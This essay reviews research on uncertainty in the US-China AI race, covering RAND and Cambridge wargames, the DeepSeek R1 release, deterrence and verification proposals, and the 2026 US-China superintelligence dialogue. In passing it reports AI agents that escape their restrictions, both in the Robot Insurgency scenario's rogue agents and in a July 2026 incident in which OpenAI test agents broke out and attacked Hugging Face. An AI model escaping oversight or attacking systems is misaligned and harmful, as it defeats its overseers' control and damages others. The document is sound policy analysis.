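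Players' views on whether AGI would give its first owner an advantage affected how seriously they considered measures that might help American AI but make relations with China less stable. Those who expected such an advantage favoured a more aggressive response that would require bypassing the government's usual procedures. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about dangers to humanity wanted to speed up American AI work or counter China's, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China.

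These results suggest that uncertainty about what AGI would be worth matters at least as much as uncertainty about progress. Two players could read the same report about a Chinese programme and recommend opposite policies because they disagreed about AGI's value. The players also had trouble judging the American company's claim. A government whose AI industry is private may have to rely on a company's own account of how far its country has come.

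Two Moonshots did not test what happens when leaders know more or less, because every group received the same reports. Players brought different beliefs with them, so those who believed in a large first-mover advantage may also have been more hawkish about China in general. China's actions were scripted, so the exercise couldn't show whether Chinese leaders would have held back, hidden their work or struck first.

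A second scenario, Robot Insurgency, did change what players knew during the game. RAND ran it four times. In the first turn, a huge cyberattack hit the United States and the government could not tell who was responsible. About a week later in the story, it learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused the attack. According to Smith and colleagues, players favoured very different and incompatible responses depending on whether they suspected China, terrorists, a rogue AI or someone else, so they wanted the means to identify an attacker quickly. This is evidence that doubt about who is responsible can push a government towards conflicting responses. But every group learned the truth at the same point. Without comparison groups that never learned it, we can't tell how much of the change came from the new information and how much from the worsening crisis.

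Intelligence Rising is a game that researchers at Cambridge and Oxford began developing in 2018. Four teams usually represent two governments and two technology companies, and each team chooses its actions without knowing what the others are doing that turn. Teams can also keep their policies or their AI research secret. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, or almost 200 hours of play. It reports that races were destabilising, that international agreements often emerged but were hard to keep robust, and that unexpected crises could abruptly change the course of AI development. Governments mostly reacted to problems after companies had created them.

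The way the researchers collected this evidence limits its strength. Three facilitators, who had also helped design the game and write the paper, listed the lessons they had drawn and grouped them together. They had filled in a form for only 17 of the 43 games. During the game, they decided the results of players' actions, including how safe an advanced AI system turned out to be. They had also designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, so the finding that governments fall behind is partly built in. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. At least 39 of the games included some players with expert knowledge, but the players came largely from circles already interested in AI risk and may be quicker than most politicians to see AI as dangerous.

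| Exercise | Runs | Players | What the players knew | Did the information vary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | 10 to 16, all playing American officials | Intelligence on a Chinese programme and a claim by an American company | No |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | 10 to 16, all playing American officials | A cyberattack from an unknown source, and later its source | Yes, but in the same order for every group |
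| Intelligence Rising | 43 | Usually 8 to 12, in four rival teams | Rivals' moves, unless a team hid them | Yes, but the teams chose what to hide |

Secrecy in the game Intelligence Rising resembles uncertainty about a rival's AI progress, because one team may not know what another is researching. But players choose when to hide their research, and a team that plans to race may be more likely to do so. A session with a lot of secrecy and a lot of conflict would therefore not show that the secrecy caused the conflict.

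A better test would randomly assign groups to games in which rivals can or can't see each other's progress, and then count the attacks. If attacks happened in 40 percent of games when progress was hidden and 20 percent when it was visible, researchers would need about 80 games of each kind to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. With 43 games in total, they would miss it about two times in three. Even a large experiment would show only how players behave when no lives are at stake.

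In August 2026 CNAS was still recommending that the United States hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI.

### The DeepSeek surprise

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released R1 on 20 January 2025. Anyone could download the model, and it performed about as well on many reasoning tests as OpenAI's o1, which had first appeared as a preview four months earlier. On 27 January the chip company Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss for any company. Donald Trump, a week into his second term, called R1 a wake-up call for American industry but also said that cheaper AI could be a good thing. Arnold noted that R1 also surprised senior American officials.

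People who followed Chinese AI closely had less reason to be surprised. DeepSeek had previewed its reasoning model in November and released V3, the model it built R1 on, in December. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued that V3 was roughly what one would expect from the steady fall in the cost of AI. Investors and politicians were therefore mostly surprised by things DeepSeek had already published.

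The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, and it announced a broad new rule on 13 January, a week before R1 appeared. In April it began to require licences for Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for China to comply with earlier limits. In May it dropped the January rule, and in July it agreed to let H20 sales resume. If fear of DeepSeek was behind the April restriction, either the fear soon faded or other aims outweighed it.

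The United States and China both invested more and competed harder after R1's release, as the pessimists would expect, though they would probably have spent heavily without it. On 21 January, the day after the release, OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced at the White House that they intended to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years, a project they had planned before R1 came out. In February Alphabet and Amazon announced large increases in their spending on equipment and buildings, much of it for AI. President Xi Jinping invited DeepSeek's founder to a meeting with business leaders that month, and in March China announced a state-backed fund that it hoped would attract about 1 trillion yuan for advanced technology.

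Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's app at the end of January, Taiwan and Australia kept it off government systems, and South Korea suspended new downloads. These governments mostly cited privacy and security concerns, which would have applied to a much weaker Chinese model too.

No government publicly threatened to attack DeepSeek's computers or put its forces on alert. DeepSeek reported large-scale malicious attacks on its services on 27 January and temporarily limited new registrations, but nobody publicly proved who was responsible. If a state had meant those attacks as a warning, DeepSeek would have had trouble recognising it.

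Researchers resolved some of the uncertainty quickly by testing R1 themselves, but doubts about its cost and chips lasted longer. DeepSeek had said that V3's final training run cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments, but many people took this as the cost of the whole project. Some concluded that export controls had failed because China could do without the best chips, while Amodei and others concluded that the controls should be stricter because a company that could do so much with limited chips would do more with better ones.

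One case can show that an unpleasant surprise about a rival's AI need not lead to an attack, but not how often one would. Even if one in three such surprises led to an attack, a single case would have a two-in-three chance of passing without one. R1 was also a mild test, because it narrowed the American lead without reversing it, and few officials thought that either country was months away from a decisive system. Neither the pessimists nor the optimists would have predicted an attack in that situation, so its absence doesn't favour either side. A harder test would be the discovery that a rival had hidden an advanced system, at a time when leaders believed that a lead of a few months could settle the contest.

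## Proposals to reveal, reassure or withstand, 2025 to 2026

Researchers have proposed several ways to keep a discovery like that from starting a war. Some want rivals to see more of each other's AI work. Others expect much of it to stay hidden and look for ways to make a surprise less frightening or less damaging.

### Whether speed brings clarity

The political scientist Sarah Kreps, writing in the same RAND and University of Pennsylvania collection as Fearon, argues that the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives. In this "pre-AGI zone", governments know that something important is coming but can't tell how capable their rivals are, what they intend or what would provoke them. The security dilemma is severe in this period because AI capabilities can't be counted the way missiles can. She concludes that reaching AGI quickly, with progress that rivals can watch, could be safer than a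 long approach that they can't.

Kreps also expects AGI itself to help, because governments could use it to simulate a crisis and see, for example, how a blockade might affect politics inside the other country. If rivals built their simulations on similar assumptions, they might agree on a move's likely consequences. She concedes that such systems could compound a mistaken assumption or make things up, so she wants armed forces to start testing them early.

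Kreps's argument assumes "a moderate level of transparency", in which governments and leading companies could follow test results, the scale of training runs and similar signs while developers kept their designs and data private. Faster development does nothing to create this transparency. Kreps admits that openness involves a prisoner's dilemma, since a state that reveals its work to a secretive rival may lose out, and she thinks China might choose secrecy. She proposes small steps that outsiders can check, such as tracking chips and energy use, but these would be just as useful in a slow race.

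Moving faster also reduces the total risk only if it doesn't make each year much more dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of war through miscalculation is 2 percent a year. The total risk is then about 33 percent over a 20-year approach to AGI and about 18 percent over ten years. If the faster race doubles the yearly risk, the ten-year total is also about 33 percent, so moving faster doesn't reduce it.

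Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in the next chapter that speed itself is the danger. He notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each say in their safety policies that they may relax safeguards if competitors do. Companies used to hold some models back for many months before release, but by 2025 they were reporting outside tests that lasted a few days to a few weeks. Better methods may explain some of the shortening, but he points out that companies were still releasing models with faults they could have found.

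Brundage fears that military AI systems could react to each other so quickly that a war would be under way before any leader understood what was happening. He also expects pressure for preventive war, which he calls preemptive. The United States and the Soviet Union had years to work out deterrence, whereas AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months. A government that thought it had so little time might strike on incomplete information.

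Kreps and Brundage also disagree about timing. Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If Brundage is even roughly right, there is no long ambiguous period to cut short, so the argument for hurrying fails even if Kreps is right about the danger.

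The race models also count against Kreps's proposal. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that openness makes an accident more likely when a small lead almost decides the race, and they expected races to become more decisive near the end, which is when Kreps would have rivals watching each other closely. Visible progress could therefore reduce the risk of war, her main concern, while increasing the risk of a disaster caused by neglecting safety, which is theirs.

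Her historical evidence is also mixed. She attributes the crises of 1945 to 1962 to deep uncertainty, but the most dangerous one, over Cuba, came a year after Washington learned from satellites how few missiles the Soviet Union had.

Published test results may still leave governments unsure who is stronger. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that tests of AI's abilities are imprecise and often inaccurate. Two governments could read the same results, disagree about who was stronger, and go to war, each expecting to win. The disclosures Kreps proposes would therefore reduce progress uncertainty more than payoff uncertainty.

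### Protecting, threatening and reassuring

In his chapter of the collection, Karl Mueller examines how a state can discourage preventive attacks on its AI work. He argues that the real pace of progress and the real effects of AGI matter less than what leaders believe about them. On this view, accurate information helps only if leaders accept it, and American leaders did not accept the inspectors' findings in Iraq.

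He sorts the options into three approaches. *Protect and preempt* makes an attack look unlikely to succeed. A state can defend its data centres, harden them, hide them or spread the work over more sites. The state must pay most of the cost in advance, and an attacker can still target any weak point that remains. Hiding the work also leaves the rival less sure how far the work has progressed, which can increase the fear that could lead to an attack. The approach can also include striking the rival's means of attack first, which risks escalation.

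*Threaten and respond* deters attacks by threatening retaliation. The United States and China already have the forces for this, so it may be cheaper than protecting everything. But the threat works best against large, visible attacks, because a saboteur who expects to remain anonymous has little to fear. Threatening only the attacker's AI industry may also not deter a state that is losing the race, since it might gladly lose its weaker industry if the leader lost its industry too.

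Mueller writes that an exact red line makes retaliation more credible but lets a rival come right up to it, while a vaguer threat might have kept the rival further away. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival has automated half of its AI research and gains 0.5 from each further percentage point. The threatening state will sabotage the programme at 80 percent, which would end it, and the rival would lose another 100. If the state announces the line, the rival goes to 79 percent and stops. If the rival knows only that the line is equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 100 percent, the next point carries a 2 percent risk of losing 100. That expected loss of 2 is greater than the gain of 0.5, so the rival stays at 50 percent.

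The result changes if the loss from sabotage is only 5. The expected loss from each step is then smaller than the gain until the state reaches about 90 percent, so under a vague threat it continues past 80 and is sabotaged. An announced line would still stop it at 79. A vague threat holds a rival further back when the punishment is heavy, but a state that can threaten only light punishment does better to announce an exact line.

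*Reassure and reward* makes peace look more attractive. Mueller recalls that Japan's leaders attacked in 1941 out of strategic desperation, and thinks Chinese leaders who expected a decisive defeat in AI might feel similarly desperate. The United States could offer joint development, more openness about its aims, or even data centres deliberately left vulnerable, though this last offer conflicts with the need to protect them. Reputations also change slowly, and rivals give more weight to a state's actions than to its words.

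Mueller prefers measures that help one approach without damaging another, such as a better ability to identify who carried out a covert attack. He also advises a leading state with an insecure rival not to oversell what AGI could do in war. This is good advice, because exaggerated claims make the rival expect to lose more by waiting. But he admits that companies, which want to attract investors, have more influence over these claims than the American government does.

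Mueller's framework leaves little room for escalation risk in Schelling's sense. He presumes that wars do not start by accident and considers the historical evidence for this strong, though he accepts that a small war can grow into a big one. No nuclear crisis has yet led to war by accident, which supports his view, but the record is short and includes the near-misses of October 1962.

### Checking that nobody is building it

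Other researchers propose that rivals agree not to build superintelligence and verify that both comply. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the usual argument for racing, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. They argue that if so, a race could provoke a war, produce a system that nobody controls, or give a few people unlimited power at home, so each state should prefer that neither builds it. They call this a trust dilemma, which is the coordination game from the RAND report on racing.

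In Katzke and Futerman's example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Holding back is then better for a state as long as it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. This is why they think verification can work even if it is far from perfect.

How sure a state must be that its rival will hold back depends heavily on how good it would be to win alone. If the lone racer got 9 instead of 2, a state would need to be more than 50 percent sure. Another of their examples requires even more confidence. The United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which it considers equally bad, so it builds. Inspections would have to bring that 20 percent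 below 10 before holding back made sense, which means Washington would need to be more than 90 percent sure that China would not build. Counting the risks of war and of tyranny at home against building, as Katzke and Futerman would, lowers the confidence required, but nobody knows by how much.

Inspectors also have to see enough to confirm that a state is complying, but not so much that they learn how to attack it. Katzke and Futerman cite Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that this trade-off is the main reason arms control is rare. The trade-off is easiest to manage when a weapon looks different from civilian technology and plays little part in the rest of the economy. Katzke and Futerman think that a superintelligence project would meet both conditions, because it would need the very largest data centres and nobody would depend on it yet. Satellites could find the buildings, and auditors,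 whistleblowers and checks built into the chips could handle the rest of the verification.

Vaynman is more pessimistic about AI in general. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, she and Tristan Volpe place it in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and mixed together everywhere. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel with common standards, such as separate hardware for military AI, so that outsiders can distinguish it from civilian AI. This would make weapons easier to recognise but would not show how close a company's commercial research was to superintelligence.

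Katzke and Futerman's hopes therefore depend on superintelligence projects looking different from work on commercial models. That is doubtful if companies reach superintelligence by gradually improving commercial models, as Abecassis expected when he criticised MAIM's red lines. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that verification would be harder if developers could train such a system with much less computing power or across many sites.

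### Promising not to use the lead

The leading state could instead try to convince its rivals that it would not use its advantage to destroy them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might do this. The United States would face Fearon's commitment problem, made harder because the people in charge may change, or their aims may grow as more becomes possible.

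Most of the usual ways to show good faith work badly here. A sacrifice normally proves sincerity because an insincere state would not make it. But a government that planned to dominate others would gain even more than a peaceful one from being left alone until it was strong enough, so it would make the sacrifice too. A public promise is normally credible because breaking it would damage a government's reputation, but a state with overwhelming power might stop caring about its reputation.

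Patell and Guest see more promise in a deposit that the United States would lose if it broke its word. It could keep many of its AI chips in a country outside its control and use them remotely, knowing that the host could seize or destroy them. They acknowledge that a deposit that looks huge today might be trivial to a state with powerful AI, and that an aggressive United States might take it back by force. Measures available sooner include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave, and giving Congress more say over the use of force. They think each would be too weak alone but several together might be enough. Some could backfire by making other countries suspect that new weapons were on the way.

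Reassuring a rival is easier when it is unsure of several things at once. It may doubt that AI can bring decisive power, that the United States is on track to get it, or that Washington would use it to crush others. Suppose, for illustration, that the rival would lose 30 by attacking and 100 if the United States crushed it, and that it sees a 50 percent chance that a United States with decisive power would crush it. If it is certain about the first two points, its expected loss from waiting is 50, so it attacks unless reassurance lowers the 50 percent to below 30. If it gives each of the first two points only an 80 percent chance, its expected loss from waiting is 32, and lowering the 50 percent to 46 is enough to prevent an attack.

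Progress uncertainty and payoff uncertainty therefore help the leader reassure its rival, provided the rival weighs the probabilities instead of planning for the worst. The proposal conflicts with Kreps's, because evidence that the United States was about to reach AGI would remove one of the doubts that made a modest promise sufficient.

### Making mistakes survivable

Mazarr, the RAND critic of MAIM, proposes an alternative he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would also gather as much intelligence as it could on AI work in China and elsewhere, keep up in AI development, and make its data centres and wider society better able to withstand attacks and accidents. He puts resilience at the centre because he wants an attacker to be certain of a response.

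Mazarr would hide and disperse parts of the American AI industry while watching the Chinese one as closely as possible. These two aims may conflict, because if China did the same, each side's concealment would defeat the other's intelligence gathering. His promise not to attack would reduce threshold uncertainty, but a rival that believed it would also have less to fear from racing ahead. He accepts that there is too little trust for promises to be enough, so they would be only a starting point.

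Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, go further in accepting uncertainty. They would make the American AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-based military capabilities as they appear, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. The aim is for the country to be able to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes. In a podcast RAND (2026) published in September, they compared the period before AGI to shooting the rapids on an unmapped river, where staying upright matters more than the finishing time.

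The name comes from nuclear strategy, in which a force that can survive an attack need not respond at once. Frelinger describes the system of the late 1960s, when both superpowers had such forces, as more forgiving of errors and misunderstandings. The two sides had also learned more about each other by then, so survivable weapons were not the only reason the rivalry calmed down.

The earlier example of a warning system shows how this could work for AI. The government would lose 20 by attacking and 100 from a rival's breakthrough, so it attacked after an alarm that meant a one-in-three chance of danger. If better defences cut the loss from a breakthrough to 50, the government attacks only when the chance of danger is above 40 percent. It therefore waits after the same alarm, even though it knows no more than before.

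Resilience helps less as the feared loss grows. If the government expects to lose 1,000 from a rival's breakthrough and its defences halve that loss, it will still attack when it puts the chance of a breakthrough above 4 percent. Rideout therefore suits a world in which AI brings large but manageable shocks, which is roughly what Mazarr expects. It offers much less to a government that fears total and permanent defeat.

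Hendrycks and his co-authors warned against heavy fortification because a rival that was counting on sabotage might act before the defences were ready, much as Israel bombed the Osirak reactor before it held fuel. Mueller thinks most protective measures alarm others much less than weapons do. He is probably right about backup power supplies and spare data centres, but less clearly right about moving the most advanced work somewhere nobody can reach.

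| Proposal | What it would reduce | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, visible progress (Kreps) | Progress uncertainty, if developers disclose enough | Payoff uncertainty until AGI arrives, and the temptation to neglect safety |
| Exact red lines (one of Mueller's options) | Threshold uncertainty | Progress uncertainty, including whether a rival has crossed the line |
| A verified agreement (Katzke and Futerman) | Progress uncertainty about forbidden projects | Payoff uncertainty, and doubt about how others would punish a cheat |
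| Promises by the leader (Patell and Guest) | The loss that rivals expect if they fall behind | Progress and payoff uncertainty, which make the promises easier to believe |
| Resilient Equilibrium (Mazarr) | Progress uncertainty through intelligence, threshold uncertainty through pledges | Payoff uncertainty |
| AGI Rideout (Frelinger and Mueller) | The cost of being wrong | Most of the uncertainty itself |

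### The American and Chinese governments start talking

By late 2026 Washington and Beijing had not fully adopted any of these strategies, but they had begun to talk about AI. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on 21 September that the two sides had discussed AI during trade consultations. Trump and Xi then met in Washington. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the White House said that a new "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reported that the two countries had also agreed on a channel for AI incidents.

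The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave more detail in a speech in New York in November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reported him as saying that the United States had established the dialogue as a first step. The two governments were setting up a direct channel to warn each other promptly of serious incidents, and he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*, relaying a report in The Hindu, adds that he hoped to advance the dialogue when Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November.

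Neither account of the speech mentions a past session, so it remains unconfirmed whether the exchange due by November was held. A meeting in Beijing on 12 November was a separate forum, which Anews' *China, US hold political dialogue as Xi set to host Trump* (2026) describes as a general political dialogue attended by party representatives, businesspeople and scholars.

The incident channel mainly addresses escalation risk. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their restrictions and attacked another American company, Hugging Face. If a similar attack hit a Chinese power company, Beijing might mistake it for an American operation. That mistake could affect its response, since players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise chose different responses depending on whom they suspected. An early call could prevent it. In the University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China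 cannot slow the AI race* (2026), Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du argue that the two countries can cooperate in this way without trusting each other or slowing down, since both want to contain such incidents. They also point out that whoever reports a failure bears the consequences and may expose its weaknesses to attackers.

The channel was not designed to show either government how close the other is to a decisive system or what such a system would be worth. Brundage notes that Washington and Moscow set up their hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis, so an AI channel agreed before a comparable crisis is an improvement. He also warns that hotlines may be too slow for a war between automated systems. A government that had ordered an attack could also use the channel to call it an accident, so the other side would still need its own way to find out what had happened.
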